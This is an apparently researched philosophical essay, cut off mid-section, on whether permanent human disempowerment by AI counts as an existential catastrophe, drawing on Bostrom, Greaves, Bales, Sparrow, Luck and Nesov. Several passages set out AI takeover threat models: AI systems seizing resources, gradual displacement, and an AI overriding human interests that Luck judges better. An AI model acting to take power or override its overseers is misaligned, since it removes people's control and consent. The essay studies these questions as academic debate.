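# Whether disempowerment by AI is a catastrophe of its own kind or one point on a single scale of long-run value

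## What an existential catastrophe is, and what it means to be disempowered

An existential catastrophe is an event that ends humanity early or permanently destroys most of the value its future could have had. Human extinction is the standard example. Many writers on artificial intelligence list the disempowerment of humanity alongside extinction, meaning a state in which AI systems rather than humans decide the course of civilisation. Humans may survive in such a state and even live well.

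People who think about the long-run future disagree about how much it matters that disempowerment is classed as an existential catastrophe. Some hold that permanent loss of human control belongs in a separate category with extinction, so that avoiding it comes before everything else. Others treat it as one factor among many that make a future better or worse. They think two good futures can differ in value by more than a disempowered future differs from an ordinary good one. The two groups disagree partly about facts and partly about values, but a fair amount of the disagreement comes from the definitions.

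### Parfit's two wars

The philosopher Derek Parfit made a comparison in *Reasons and Persons* (1984) that shows why anyone would set one class of disasters apart. Nick Bostrom quotes it at length in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013). Parfit imagined peace, a nuclear war that kills 99 per cent of the world's people, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. Each outcome is worse than the one before it, and Parfit asked which of the two steps down is bigger.

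Parfit expected most people to say that the step from peace to the 99 per cent war is the greater one, and it does account for most of the deaths. In a world of eight billion, that step kills 7.92 billion people, and going on to kill everyone adds another 80 million. Parfit thought the step from 99 to 100 per cent was very much greater. He argued that the Earth will stay habitable for at least another billion years and civilisation is only a few thousand years old, so nearly all of civilised history may still lie ahead, and only the war that kills everyone is sure to prevent it.

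Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019), in *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, tested his guess about the majority. They replaced "peace", which has pleasant associations, with "no catastrophe", and the nuclear war with an unspecified catastrophe. They also cut the smaller death toll from 99 to 80 per cent, to make humanity's recovery more plausible. Participants ranked the three outcomes. Those who put no catastrophe first and extinction last then said which of the two differences was greater, and anyone who chose the difference between 80 and 100 per cent counted as finding extinction "uniquely bad".

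In the main study, researchers randomly assigned 1,251 British participants to five groups. The control group read the plain version. The second group read a version in which the catastrophe struck zebras, and the third read one in which it sterilised people instead of killing them. The fourth group read a reminder to consider long-term consequences, including that humanity could recover from the partial disaster. The fifth read a utopia version, in which humanity, if it did not go extinct, would go on for a very long time in a world without war, crime or depression. The researchers repeated all five versions with 855 Americans, and ran only the control and utopia versions with 196 Oxford students and with 71 people who named reducing existential risk as their most important cause. The table gives the share of each group who found extinction uniquely bad.

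| Version | British public | US public | Oxford students | People devoted to reducing existential risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 23% | 19% | 37% | 86% |
| Zebras | 44% | 35% | | |
| Sterilisation | 47% | 29% | | |
| Long-term reminder | 50% | 39% | | |
| Utopia | 77% | 67% | 77% | 95% |

Parfit was right about the majority. The zebra and sterilisation results suggest that sympathy for the victims leads people to focus on the death count, although the sterilisation effect just missed statistical significance in the American sample. The reminder roughly doubled the share in both countries, which suggests that many people had not been thinking about the future at all.

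Schubert and colleagues attribute the further rise in the utopia group to the quality of the future. That is plausible, but other differences between the texts may have contributed. The utopia text guaranteed recovery, whereas the reminder only left it open, and the utopia text added that extinction would destroy all human knowledge and culture. These differences don't undermine the broader finding that how bad people find the end of humanity depends on what they think would have come afterwards.

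Nobody in these studies judged a future in which humanity survives but machines are in control. Parfit's reasoning still applies to that case. If extinction is especially bad because of the future it removes, then any other event that removes about as much of the future should be about as bad.

### Bostrom's category and Maxipok

In *Existential Risks* (2002), Bostrom defined an existential risk as one whose bad outcome would "annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential". He sorted these outcomes into bangs (sudden extinction), crunches (human life continues but can never develop into something greater), shrieks (an advanced civilisation arises but realises only a narrow band of what was possible and desirable) and whimpers (an advanced civilisation slowly and irrevocably loses what we value).

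Bostrom's 2013 paper lists four kinds of existential catastrophe. The first is human extinction. In the second, permanent stagnation, humanity survives but never reaches technological maturity, a level of productivity and control over nature close to the feasible maximum. In the third, flawed realisation, humanity reaches maturity but in a way that is "dismally and irremediably flawed", meaning that only a small part of the possible value can be achieved and nobody can feasibly fix this. In the fourth, subsequent ruination, humanity makes a good start at maturity, but later developments permanently ruin it.

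AI catastrophes can fall into more than one of these classes. In 2002 Bostrom classified a badly programmed superintelligence as a bang, because he imagined it killing everyone while it turned the solar system into a calculating device. In his 2013 example of a flawed realisation, machines without consciousness replace biological minds, leaving a rich and capable civilisation with arguably no one there to enjoy it. If a future in which AI rules and humans survive is an existential catastrophe at all, it would most naturally count as a flawed realisation too.

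That "if" comes from how Bostrom defined the categories. By "humanity" he means Earth-originating intelligent life, so the replacement of *Homo sapiens* by some successor need not be a catastrophe. He also points out that extinction and stagnation have purely descriptive criteria, whereas calling something a flawed realisation or a ruination takes a value judgement. For example, calling a well-fed, peaceful, AI-run world dismally flawed requires a judgement about how much better things could have gone.

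Bostrom argued that anyone acting from impersonal concern for humankind should normally treat reducing existential risk as the dominant consideration. Suppose the Earth supports a billion people at a time for a billion years, each living about a century. That makes 10^16 lives. Cutting the risk of losing them by a millionth of one percentage point would then save 100 million lives in expectation. The figures grow far larger if people can settle space or minds can run on computers. Bostrom offered Maxipok as a rule of thumb: "Maximise the probability of an 'OK outcome'", where an OK outcome is anything short of existential catastrophe.

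In "Astronomical Waste" (2003), the best-known paper related to the rule, Bostrom argued that minimising existential risk should be "priority number one, two, three and four" for utilitarians who add up everyone's welfare and are neutral about risk. The name Maxipok and nearly the same wording of the rule had already appeared in his 2002 paper. However, *Beyond Existential Risk*, an essay questioning Maxipok from the research organisation Forethought, quotes the 2003 line and says that he argued for the rule later.

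In both versions Bostrom says the rule is not absolute, because there are other moral ends. He also distinguishes it from maximin, the principle of choosing the act whose worst possible outcome is least bad. Nobody can rule out sudden cosmic destruction, so maximin would have us act as if doom were imminent and, as Bostrom puts it, start partying as if there were no tomorrow.

### Four ways to draw the line

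*Concepts of existential catastrophe* (Greaves 2023) considers the possible definitions in turn. The simplest equates existential catastrophe with the extinction of the human species. That cannot be quite right, because the heat death of the universe will eventually end humanity, and no one would call that a catastrophe in any sense that matters for decisions. It also should not matter which species survives or on which planet. Greaves therefore changes the definition to the premature extinction of Earth-originating, intelligent, sentient life. This still leaves out a permanent collapse to subsistence living and a permanent worldwide tyranny, both of which worry the people who study these risks about as much as extinction does.

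A second approach counts an event as an existential catastrophe if, looking back from the end of history, it caused the loss of a large fraction of the value of humanity's future. Greaves measures that value as what would be lost if humanity died out at once and painlessly, so she doesn't have to define an absolute zero for value. The drawback is that nobody can be sure at the time whether an event qualifies, since a dictatorship that looks permanent may fall. Even helping a stranger across the road could count as a catastrophe, if it changed who was born and so produced a tyrant a century later. Greaves finds this strange but sees no practical harm in the label, because no one could have foreseen the result and not helping was just as likely to end badly.

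The third approach replaces value with expected value, the average over possible futures, each weighted by its probability. In symbols, an event C is an existential catastrophe if

E[V] − E[V | C] > α × (E[V] − E[V | X])

Here V is the value of the world's whole history and X is immediate, painless extinction. The left side is the drop in expected value that comes with C. The bracket on the right is the expected value of humanity's future beforehand, and α is the cut-off. Greaves suggests that α might be 90 per cent, but says 50 per cent would also be reasonable. She accepts this vagueness because she thinks the concept itself is vague in the same way.

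The formula needs one repair. Suppose an AI-backed dictatorship has made itself permanent, but only its inner circle knows, and everyone else still hopes to overthrow it. When the truth comes out, expected value plunges, so the formula counts the discovery as an existential catastrophe. It seems more natural to say that the catastrophe happened earlier and people have just found out. Greaves's preferred remedy is counterfactual imaging, which means asking how things would go if C happened while setting aside anything for which C would only be evidence. Discovering that the dictatorship is permanent does not make it permanent, so the discovery no longer counts as a catastrophe.

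Toby Ord's definition in *The Precipice* (2020), "the destruction of humanity's longterm potential", belongs to a fourth family, as does Bostrom's. Greaves regards the two as essentially equivalent, because Ord's definition doesn't need to mention extinction separately when an extinct humanity has no potential. Her difficulty is with the word "potential". If it means the best future that remains possible, then a worldwide dictatorship with a 1 per cent chance of being overthrown has not destroyed humanity's potential, because the best future is still possible. It could instead mean how well things would be expected to go if humanity acted as wisely as it could, but in many of the feared scenarios the problem is that humanity will not act that wisely. She concludes that the reading that works is, again, expected value.

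She prefers to define an existential catastrophe as a permanent loss of a large part of the expected value of humanity's future. She requires permanence to exclude an artificial case in which a sadist creates an astronomical number of tormented people in the twenty-first century and life then returns to normal. The loss could be as large as that from extinction, but the case is unlike anything people who study existential risk have in mind.

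Judging whether anything other than extinction is an existential catastrophe requires a scale of value and a cut-off. If extinction is worth 0, the best feasible future 100, and a future under AI control 30, then AI control would mean losing 70 per cent of the best feasible value. That would be an existential catastrophe if the cut-off were a 50 per cent loss, but not if it were 90 per cent.

The baseline matters as much as the threshold. Greaves measures the loss against the value expected beforehand, which may be well below the best possible. If the expected value was 80, a fall to 30 loses 62.5 per cent, and whether that is a catastrophe again depends on the threshold. If the expected value was only 40, the same fall loses 25 per cent and is not a catastrophe on either threshold. On this definition, someone pessimistic about ordinary futures therefore has less reason to class an AI-run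 future worth 30 with extinction.

In 2015, Owen Cotton-Barratt and Ord proposed the concept of an existential eucatastrophe, an event as good as an existential catastrophe is bad. In Greaves's version, the event raises expected value by an amount comparable to or greater than the total expected value before it. The origin of life and the industrial revolution may be past examples, and friendly advanced AI could be a future one.

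Whether an event counts as a catastrophe or as a missed eucatastrophe can depend solely on the prior odds. Suppose the future is worth 100 if humans keep control and 20 if they lose it. At even odds, the expected value is 60. Losing control removes two-thirds of that and keeping control adds two-thirds, so work to keep humans in control both lowers the chance of a catastrophe and raises the chance of a eucatastrophe. If people were already 95 per cent sure that humans would lose control, the expected value would be 24. Losing control would then remove only a sixth of it, too little to meet either cut-off, while keeping control would multiply it about fourfold. The classification changes even though each future is worth the same as before, which is a reason to be cautious about any argument that infers how bad a future is from the label "existential catastrophe" alone.

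### Losing control by degrees

"Disempowerment" describes who makes decisions, so it can be defined without a scale of value. Adam Bales (2024), in *AI takeover and human disempowerment*, distinguishes three forms: domination, in which AI systems hold illegitimate power over people; incapacitation, in which people lose the capacity to build good lives for themselves; and disenfranchisement, in which humanity loses its influence over the decisions that shape civilisation. Disenfranchisement fits the sense of disempowerment in dispute. It can occur without the other two. People might have homes, friends and meaningful work, and take orders from nobody, but still have no say in where civilisation is heading.

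Disempowerment is also a matter of degree, as Bales shows with a case in which humans keep most of the Earth's resources while AI systems build a civilisation across the rest of the galaxy. The AI systems might leave humans their planet because they care about them slightly, or because humans have weapons that make the planet not worth taking. Humans would govern themselves on Earth but have almost no influence in civilisation as a whole. Bales leaves it somewhat open whether to call this disempowerment, and he doubts that the choice of word can be separated from how bad the situation would be. He suggests that the answer depends partly on whether the AI civilisation is itself morally desirable, and partly on whether morality demands that vast resources go to good ends whenever they can.

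Disempowerment could happen in several ways. Bales examines takeover, in which AI systems actively seize power. He warns that AI gaining power does not by itself mean that humans lose it. Gaining power over other people reduces theirs, but gaining the power to get things done need not. A researcher who cures a cancer, for example, gains wealth and leaves other people more capable too. To disempower humans, AI systems would have to take what humans need or use what they have gained against human interests.

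How far AI systems would go depends heavily on their goals. A trading system whose goal is to make ever more money, with no limit on time or scale, has a reason to take control of civilisation's resources. One whose only goal is to give sound advice on a single trade within the next minute has almost no reason to do so. AI systems could also get human labour or head off human resistance without force. Bales points out that an AI system might do better by trading than by using force if the humans it faces have AI allies of their own.

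Humans could also be disempowered gradually, without AI seizing power. As people hand more tasks to AI systems, the world may grow so complex that humans can no longer understand it or meaningfully shape what happens. Bales mentions this possibility without pursuing it. He also notes that many systems with modest goals might together push humans aside, even if none of them aimed to. Gradual disempowerment would fit poorly with definitions of catastrophe as an event, because there would be no particular day on which humanity lost control.

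Two related cases fall outside the definition. In the first, a small group of people uses AI to seize power, so nearly everyone is disempowered, but humans still make the decisions. In the second, AI systems shape what people want, so that people freely choose what the AI systems would have chosen, and humans formally keep their influence. Bales does not count this as disenfranchisement, though he says it raises similar issues.

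The number of deaths is a separate matter, since an AI takeover might kill everyone, a great many people, or no one. Bales sets extinction aside in his paper, but he notes that it would in all likelihood end humanity's influence, and that losing influence would remove a safeguard against extinction, because many important decisions now lie with people who want humanity to continue.

Disempowerment can also be temporary. Permanent disempowerment can never be reversed and leaves humanity's descendants a trivial share of the resources they could have reached. "Never" has to mean something like "almost certainly never", because a small chance of escape nearly always remains. For the same reason, a 1 per cent chance of revolt does not stop Greaves's dictatorship from counting as an existential catastrophe.

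None of this settles whether permanent disempowerment is an existential catastrophe. Under Greaves's definitions, rule by AI need not be one if the successors are intelligent and sentient. Even rule by AI systems that feel nothing could avoid being one if they created many other beings with good lives. One could add "loss of human control" to the definition, and Greaves allows that descriptive wording can help focus attention on the cases that matter. But this builds the definer's values and forecasts into the term, and readers who don't share them will think the definition covers the wrong cases.

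### Three claims in one

People who call disempowerment an existential catastrophe may be making any of three claims. The first is that it is worse in kind than ordinary losses, so that no amount of improvement elsewhere could make up for it. The second is that possible futures cluster near zero value and around one high value, with little in between (a claim known as Dichotomy), and that disempowerment belongs in the lower cluster. The third is that avoiding disempowerment is the best thing to aim at, as part of following Maxipok.

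A person can accept any one of these claims without the others. Someone might measure all futures on a single scale, see loss of control as no different in kind from other harms, and think that nearly every future is worth either about 100 or about 2, with the AI-run ones at 2. For that person, Maxipok follows from arithmetic. Someone else might accept the two clusters but put AI-run futures in the upper one, expecting the machines to fill the galaxy with flourishing lives, and so see little value in preventing them. A third person might believe that loss of control is worse in kind than any other harm, but also that nothing anyone does today will change its probability, and so spend their effort on something else.

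Surveys about extinction suggest that the public separates how bad an outcome is from how much priority it deserves. In *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*, Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026) found that 66 per cent of 251 American respondents said extinction within the next hundred years would be bad. The same respondents ranked reducing the risk sixth among eight tasks for society, behind healthcare, poverty, education, homelessness, and law and order. The framing matters a good deal, since 63 per cent of a separate American sample agreed that reducing the risk should be the very highest priority when the researchers asked about it in isolation.

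In a further experiment, Coleman and colleagues asked 1,000 Americans how likely extinction would have to be before preventing it became the top priority. Half were first asked the same question about the death of everyone in a city of a million, which lowered the median answer for extinction from 20 per cent to 9.5 per cent. But when dividing limited resources between extinction risk and current problems such as healthcare and education, this half gave extinction risk no significantly greater weight than the other half did.

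## Reasons to count loss of control as a harm of its own kind

Anyone who says that disempowerment is worse in kind than ordinary losses needs a reason other than the size of the loss. Four reasons come up most often. The first is that people ruled by AI are not free, however well they live. The second is that AI rule would wrong living people who never agreed to it. The third is that people care about human projects and want humans to carry them on. The fourth is that a permanent limit on human growth may be the one harm that would remain even if AI systems were mildly kind.

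Any of these reasons might show that measures of welfare leave something out, but showing that no amount of welfare could make up for its loss requires a further argument. Blindness is a different kind of harm from losing money, yet courts award money for it and workers accept a small risk of it for better pay.

### Self-government

In 1970 the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky said that once computers got control, humans would survive only as long as the computers allowed it and, with luck, might be kept as pets. Sparrow (2023) argues in *Friendly AI will still be our master* that even the lucky outcome would be a disaster. He draws on Philip Pettit, a philosopher in the republican tradition, who defines freedom as the absence of domination. One party dominates another to the extent that it can arbitrarily interfere in choices the other is in a position to make. Interference is arbitrary when the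 person subject to it has no control over it, whatever the motive. A horse whose rider lets it wander where it likes is therefore still unfree, because the rider can pull the reins at any moment.

Luck (2024), in *Freedom, AI and God*, lays out Sparrow's argument in numbered premises. Slightly condensed, it runs:

1. We should want to be free, and so we should not want anything to dominate us.
2. Anything that can interfere arbitrarily in our choices dominates us.
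3. A friendly superintelligence, meaning an AI far more capable than people and well disposed towards them, could interfere arbitrarily in our choices.
4. So we should not want a friendly superintelligence to exist.

Most of the dispute is about the third premise. Sparrow argues that a friendly AI that interfered only for our own good would still be a dictator, even if a benevolent one. He sees some merit in having the AI ask people what they want and carry out their decisions, but he thinks citizens are free under a government only because they can check its power and in the end overthrow it. Hardly anyone who writes about superintelligence expects people to be able to overthrow one. Sparrow also doubts that engineers could build an AI that could never want to harm us, and he warns that locking in an AI's motives might also lock in a mistaken idea of people's interests.

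He also uses Pettit's "eyeball test", which is whether people can look each other in the eye without fear or deference. People who depend on an AI's goodwill would have good reason to flatter it and would find it hard to plan without worrying how it might react.

An older argument against rule by experts is that no human knows enough to rule. *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (2026) points out that a superintelligence might seem to meet the standard of knowledge that the political scientist Robert Dahl thought no human could meet. Anyone who still objects to its rule must object to the arrangement itself. Pettit offers one such objection. He holds that a state's coercion avoids domination only if citizens have an equal share of control over those in power. *AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* (2025) offers another, which is that legitimate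 authority depends on people authorising it conditionally, as relative equals. It argues that nobody is qualified to resist a judgement that everyone regards as superintelligent, so the authorisation would become unconditional and the deference blind. People would also lose part of the basis of their self-respect, which comes from seeing themselves as sources of valid claims. The paper accepts using AI to help a public work out what it thinks, as long as the results are not binding.

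Luck replies by applying the same argument to God. He uses the philosopher Richard Swinburne's conception of God as all-powerful, all-knowing and perfectly free, from which Swinburne derives perfect goodness. Such a God could interfere in human choices at will, and nobody could remove him. If Sparrow is right, we should not want God to exist. Anyone who would welcome God's existence has to reject one of Sparrow's premises, and Luck rejects the first.

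Luck argues against it by comparing two futures. In both, a rich and decadent humanity grows afraid of rivals and plans to attack every alien civilisation that has superintelligence or is close to it. In one future, the AI cannot act against human interests, and humanity destroys or dominates all other sentient life. In the other, the AI can act against human interests, and it stops the attack. Luck thinks the second future is better even though AI dominates humanity in it. He concludes that people should want optimal freedom, meaning as much freedom as is compatible with a ruler that interferes only when that is right. He compares this with parenting. The philosopher Anca Gheaus argues that stripping parents of all arbitrary power over their children would deprive the children of care and intimacy, so parents should keep some of this power but dominate their children as little as possible.

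Luck's examples show that freedom is sometimes worth giving up, but they do less to show that permanent rule by AI would be acceptable. The AI in his second future protects third parties from a massacre, but a police force that answers to the public could in principle do the same without dominating anyone. The comparison with parenting also doesn't fit permanent rule, because children grow up and leave their parents' control. Luck accepts that adults are not vulnerable in the way children are, and he is not confident that a friendly superintelligence would be the right kind of ruler.

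Paternalism, or overriding people for their own good, is the harder case. Price and Vold's *Living with artificial intelligence* describes a trade-off between safety and autonomy. For safety, people want machines that are ethically superhuman, but many people behave much less ethically than that some of the time, and such machines might end up policing them. On Pettit's definition, imposing your own reading of another person's interests is domination even if your reading is better. Luck leaves open how much paternalism is justified. Some philosophers would allow only small nudges, while John Kleinig would allow more direct interference if it respects how people rank their own projects. An AI that followed Kleinig's rule would be easier to live under, but people would still depend on its choosing to follow it.

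Sparrow allows that there might be circumstances in which we should agree to become AI's pet, though the benefits would have to be spectacular. Pettit says that non-domination comes in degrees of intensity and extent. So the argument shows that AI rule would take away something that measures of welfare leave out, and that this loss deserves a great deal of weight, but it gives no reason to think that nothing could compensate for it.

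Domination, as Sparrow understands it, also differs from permanent disempowerment. It begins as soon as a superintelligence has the power to interfere, even if it never interferes and even if people later regain control. Many of the futures AI safety researchers hope for are therefore unacceptable on his view, along with the ones they fear. Sparrow accepts this, since he wants people to reconsider researching AI at all. Conversely, some disempowered people may not be dominated. In Bales's example of humans who hold the Earth while AI systems settle the galaxy, the humans might have weapons good enough to keep the AI systems out. Bales also suggests that AI systems might build institutions that limit each other's power over humans. By Pettit's standard, those institutions would make humans free only if humans had some control over them.

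### Consent

The argument from consent holds that adults have a right not to have others settle the basic terms of their lives without their agreement. Putting AI in charge of civilisation would settle those terms for billions of people without asking them. Whoever did it would therefore wrong those people, even if it left them better off, much as a surgeon wrongs a patient by performing a successful operation that the patient had refused.

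Whether people are disempowered can depend on whether they consented, even when the power held over them and the results are the same. Bales borrows the example of a basketball coach who decides how the team trains and who plays where. The players have agreed to this and benefit from it, so it would be odd to say that the coach disempowers them. Some people might likewise agree to AI rule. Luck quotes Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak as saying that we want to be "the family pet and be taken care of all the time". Wozniak's consent to that would cover only himself, not others such as Sparrow.

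One reply is that the premise rules out too much. Nobody held a vote on the steam engine or the internet, and both changed ordinary life for people who would have refused them. A defender can answer that people keep some power to regulate a technology or repeal a law, whereas they could never withdraw their consent to permanent disempowerment. Even if everyone alive today voted for it, the decision would also bind people who are not yet born.

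The argument is also weaker when applied to gradual disempowerment, in which people willingly hand over one task after another, because each handover may wrong nobody. The objection would have to be that people can agree to each step without agreeing to the result. This is plausible, but it makes it much harder to say who wronged them.

This argument comes closest of the four to showing a difference in kind. Robert Nozick, in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), treated rights as "side constraints", limits on how anyone may pursue a goal, which cannot be traded against progress towards it. He declined to say whether these constraints are absolute or give way when breaking them would avert a moral catastrophe. Anyone who thinks they give way is again giving rights a very large weight on the same scale as other values.

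Even an absolute constraint would apply to acts, whereas existential catastrophe is a category of outcomes. A takeover that people reversed after ten years would violate the rights of as many living people as a permanent one. If everyone freely chose to have no children, humanity would end without any violation of rights. The argument gives AI developers a strong reason not to impose AI rule on others. It does not show that everyone else should put preventing it ahead of every other aim, just as a right not to be deceived does not make preventing lies the world's first priority.

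### Attachment to human projects

Samuel Scheffler, in *Death and the Afterlife* (2013), asks readers to imagine that they will live to a normal age but that the Earth will be destroyed thirty days after they die. In a second version, everyone becomes infertile, so humanity dies out without anyone dying early. Scheffler expects that many people would lose interest in what they were doing. A researcher might see little point in working on a cancer cure that would take decades to find, and he thinks people could also lose interest in activities with no such long-term goal. He concludes that much of what people value depends on the expectation that others will live on after them. He also thinks that valuing something usually involves wanting it to last.

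On this argument, disempowerment matters because many of the things people value are human undertakings that run across generations, such as science and self-government. Under AI rule, humans would no longer be the ones carrying them forward, so people who value these undertakings would have a reason to resist it, however much good the AI systems produced instead.

In "Rescuing Conservatism" (2011), the philosopher G. A. Cohen defended the related view that people have reason to keep a particular valuable thing even when something slightly more valuable could replace it. People don't normally drop a friend because a slightly better one comes along, and they could value humanity's role in its own history in a similar way.

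However, Scheffler's examples involve the end of humanity, and much of what he wants to last would continue in a comfortable future under AI. People could still sing, dance, tell jokes and fall in love. People still play chess today, although Price and Vold note that one program learned the game in four hours and can beat every human player. But they would lose the chance to matter in work where the result counts. Even there, a researcher who wants a cure for cancer gets what she wants if an AI finds it first, and she loses something only if she wants humans to find it.

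Attachments also vary from person to person. The roboticist Hans Moravec called future machines our "mind children", and people who see them that way may feel that their own heirs are continuing the work. They could feel this even if what the machines built had little value. People born under AI rule might not share the attachments of people alive now. The argument therefore gives us a reason to prefer human control, but it doesn't show that an impartial observer would rank the futures the same way.

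These attachments can be strong and still have limits. Cohen's preference for existing things can be outweighed if the replacement is good enough. People give up careers and countries they love for their children, and can still think that what they gave up was irreplaceable.

### Nesov's ceiling on growth

Vladimir Nesov, who writes on the internet forum LessWrong, starts from the opposite end. He asks what would still be wrong with the future if AI systems ran it and cared about humans only slightly. His argument in *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* (2025) can be put as follows:

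1. Superintelligent AI systems will control most of the reachable universe and care at least slightly about humanity.
2. They will have all the technology there is to have, so what stays scarce for them is matter and the computing it can support.
3. Curing poverty, disease and mistreatment takes very little matter, so AI systems that care slightly will do it.
4. Giving humanity a large share of the matter would cost them what they want for their own ends, so slight care will not be enough.
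5. Humanity will therefore live well on a tiny allotment, and the permanent limit that the allotment sets is the harm that remains.

To support the first premise, Nesov says that humans would probably not let a civilisation of intelligent octopuses die out if saving it took almost no resources and carried no risk. AI systems trained on human writing might pick up at least that much concern. He thinks the comparison with farm animals is misleading, because those animals suffer as a side effect of people getting something valuable from them. A mature superintelligence would have no use for humans and so no reason to keep them in bad conditions.

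He puts the number of galaxies within reach at about four billion. A commenter under the post who defends the argument gives humanity perhaps a 2 per cent chance of getting a significant part of them and a 20 per cent chance of going extinct. The commenter assigns most of the rest, more than three-quarters, to comfortable disempowerment. These figures are one person's guesses and are not based on a model.

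In a companion post, *Levels of Doom*, Nesov divides futures into eutopia, disempowerment and extinction. To count as eutopia, a future must give biological humans the resources and freedom to become something far greater, with "no hard ceiling on relevance in the long run". A future would fail this test if AI systems let some people grow powerful but kept them in ornamental roles, or if they stopped people from thinking faster or running several copies of their minds. Nobody in a eutopia would have to change, and succeeding might be as hard as reaching the top of a profession is today. Any future that passes the test counts as eutopia, so some eutopias may fall well short of the best feasible future.

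The test is compatible with AI government. Nesov assumes that if humanity has a long future, it will live under superintelligent governance whether or not AI seized power. Sparrow objects to the power AI would have over people, and would say that people in such a future were dominated even if some of them could eventually become the AI's equals. Nesov's objection is to a permanent limit on humanity's resources and growth, so for Nesov the same future could be a good one.

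Much of the discussion under the first post is about whether AI systems would care about humans by the right amount. One commenter thinks a little less concern would lead to extinction and a little more would lead to real power-sharing. Another points to humanity's record with other species and indigenous peoples, and repeats a comparison by the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky. If AI systems surrounded the sun with solar collectors, leaving a gap for the Earth's sunlight would take about as small a share of their resources as a couple of dollars is of a billionaire's wealth, but billionaires don't hand everyone a couple of dollars. Defenders of Nesov's argument reply that humanity as a whole is a far more prominent cause than any individual, and that people do spend something on saving endangered species. They argue that it would be enough for AI systems to spend a similar fraction of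 their resources on humans.

Another commenter worries that an AI acting quickly might turn the biosphere into computers before it helped anyone. Someone replies that the AI could later rebuild humanity from genetic data and internet archives, but concedes that it would still have killed everyone now alive, while preserving what Nesov calls the future of humanity. For anyone moved by the argument from consent, killing everyone would be among the worst wrongs imaginable, even if humanity's future were preserved.

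The fourth premise also assumes that AI systems would want nearly everything for themselves. One commenter asks why they would, when so many human traditions praise moderation and detachment. One reply is that greedy agents would outgrow the others unless something restrained them. The next commenter says the greediest do not always win, since the head of a trillion-dollar company is usually less ruthless than a warlord. Another attributes this to laws and functioning states, and says humans' chances would be much better if AI systems formed a decent society of their own.

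If Nesov is right, the ceiling differs from other harms in what removing it would require, but that does not make it worse. It could be the only harm left and still be a minor one. How much humanity would lose depends on how much good the extra galaxies could have done.

The size of the allotment can also vary continuously. Humanity might get one star, one galaxy, or 1 per cent of the reachable galaxies (40 million of them). There is no obvious point at which a smaller share becomes a different kind of harm. Nesov's own account of the physics also blurs what looks like a sharper boundary, the limit on how far an individual can grow. He says that a mind avoiding the delays of communication between stars can only use the matter collected around one of them. If so, a humanity with a few hundred stars would have room for minds as large as the AI systems' own. The AI systems would have vastly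 more such minds, and humanity's lack of influence would again be a matter of its share.

Nesov thinks people are in far too much of a hurry. According to an estimate in one reply in the discussion, each few years of delay puts one more galaxy permanently out of reach, so waiting a thousand years would lose less than a millionth of the reachable total. He thinks the main remaining argument for speed is the health and life extension of people alive today. But those are the people whose consent is at stake, and some of them might prefer living comfortably under AI soon to having their distant descendants control the galaxies.

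### Whether "disempowerment" is too vague to condemn

Most people already have little say over the course of history. Nesov notes that many feel both disempowered and all right, and so see little difference between disempowerment and eutopia. A voter who has never met a minister might not notice if AI systems replaced the minister.

One answer is that millions of voters can together remove a government, though none of them could do it alone, whereas under permanent disempowerment no number of people could remove the AI systems. This answer carries less weight for people who live under dictatorships, though dictators die and regimes fall. Nesov's test suggests a different answer, that a small chance of influence is better than none. A poor family's grandchild may one day run a country or change a science, but a hard ceiling on human influence would rule this out for all of the family's descendants.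 However, a very small chance of influence usually has a small value. To treat its loss as a difference in kind, one has to think that having the chance matters in itself, apart from how many people would have gone on to gain influence.

In *The argument for near-term human disempowerment through AI*, the philosopher Leonard Dung argues that AI will permanently disempower humanity by 2100. When Leong (2024) shared the paper on the Effective Altruism Forum, Matthew Barnett objected that "disempowerment" covers two very different futures. In one, humans receive less than 1 per cent of the world's income but have a high standard of living and are generally treated well. In the other, they are permanently poor and oppressed. Barnett considers the first acceptable and roughly what he expects, and the second much worse and less likely. An author who doesn't separate them can show that some form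 of disempowerment is likely and then imply that it will be bad.

A small share of the world economy need not mean poverty. If AI made the economy a thousand times larger, half a per cent of it would be five times what the whole world earns today. Dung agreed that he could have defined the term more clearly. He said he meant something closer to the second future, or extinction, and that both conclusions would be significant.

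Barnett expects the comfortable version because fighting usually leaves both sides worse off than trading. Wei Dai, another participant, replied that rational bargaining can fail when the two sides disagree about who would win a war. If AI systems are 99 per cent sure of winning and humans think they have an even chance, each side may demand more than the other will concede.

Nesov sees the same ambiguity on both sides of the debate. People who mainly fear extinction may defend the broader claim of "disempowerment or worse", which is easier to support. People who want superintelligence for its own sake may talk about abundance and stability without saying who would be in charge.

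Barnett's distinction also affects how much the four arguments matter. Permanent poverty and oppression would be terrible even if loss of control were not a harm of its own kind. The comfortable future tests whether it is one, because the case against that future rests almost entirely on freedom, consent, attachment and the ceiling on growth.

Some would object to singling out even those. The wish never to be permanently outranked is one human need among many, and people feel it to very different degrees. Nesov's argument does give a reason to pay it special attention, since it is the need AI systems would be least likely to meet of their own accord. That matters when deciding where to put effort beforehand, but it is little guide to how much people would mind being permanently outranked. Someone who wanted a long, healthy life among friends might not mind at all.

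## Whether one harm can outrank every other difference in value

Freedom, consent and attachment to human projects can all be good reasons to resist AI rule, even if something could make up for it. To say that nothing could is a further claim, about how outcomes rank against each other. Decision theorists, who study how people should choose under uncertainty, have worked out what anyone who makes that claim has to accept.

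### What a single scale requires

Putting all possible futures on one scale of value takes at least three assumptions. The ranking must be complete, meaning that of any two futures, one is at least as good as the other. It must be transitive, so that if A is at least as good as B, and B is at least as good as C, then A is at least as good as C. It must also be continuous, meaning that if A is better than B and B is better than C, some gamble between A and C, with some chance of each, is exactly as good as getting B for sure.

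Such gambles let us measure distances on the scale. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) illustrates this with holidays. Suppose you prefer Cardiff to Bangkok and Bangkok to Amsterdam. The ranking alone doesn't show whether Bangkok is nearly as good as Cardiff or barely better than Amsterdam. But if you are indifferent between Bangkok and a gamble with a 3/4 chance of Cardiff and a 1/4 chance of Amsterdam, then Bangkok lies three-quarters of the way up from Amsterdam to Cardiff. This assumes that a gamble is worth its expected value. Expected utility theory, the standard theory of choice under risk, needs one more axiom to guarantee that.

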